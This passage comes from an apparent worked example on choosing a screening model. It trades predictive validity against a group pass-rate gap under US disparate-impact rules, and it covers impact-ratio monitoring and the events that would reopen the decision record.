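The refused model, C, is worth recording because it helps show how much validity the company would give up to reduce the gap. By choosing B over A, the head of claims gave up 0.02 of validity to reduce *d* by 0.20, or 0.10 of validity per standard deviation. Moving to C would have meant losing another 0.05 to reduce *d* by only 0.10 more, or 0.50 per standard deviation. The company's *v*, the weight it puts on reducing the gap, is therefore between 0.10 and 0.50.

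The lawyer would still have to consider whether US law allows the company to give up even 0.02 of validity. A study of 400 people can't reliably distinguish validities of 0.43 and 0.45, so the company could argue that Model B is an equally effective alternative.

An alarm set at an impact ratio of 0.8 would go off immediately, because the company expects a ratio of 0.73. The record instead compares results with the company's prediction. If the true pass rate for Black applicants is 29%, 45 or fewer out of 200 would pass only about 3% of the time, so such a result would suggest that the model or the applicant pool had changed.

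The events that reopen the record affect different entries in it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 would have reopened this record three months after approval, because it bears on whether the company may choose a model partly for its effect on the gap. A new validity study would change the evidence but not the company's values. Suppose it put Model B's validity at 0.30 and left Model A's at 0.45. Model B would then lose 0.15 of validity for the same reduction in *d*, or 0.75 per unit of reduction. The company rejected Model C at a lower rate than that, so by its own stated values it should switch to Model A. Keeping Model B anyway, if the head of claims wanted to, would be a new decision about values that needed its own reasons and approval.
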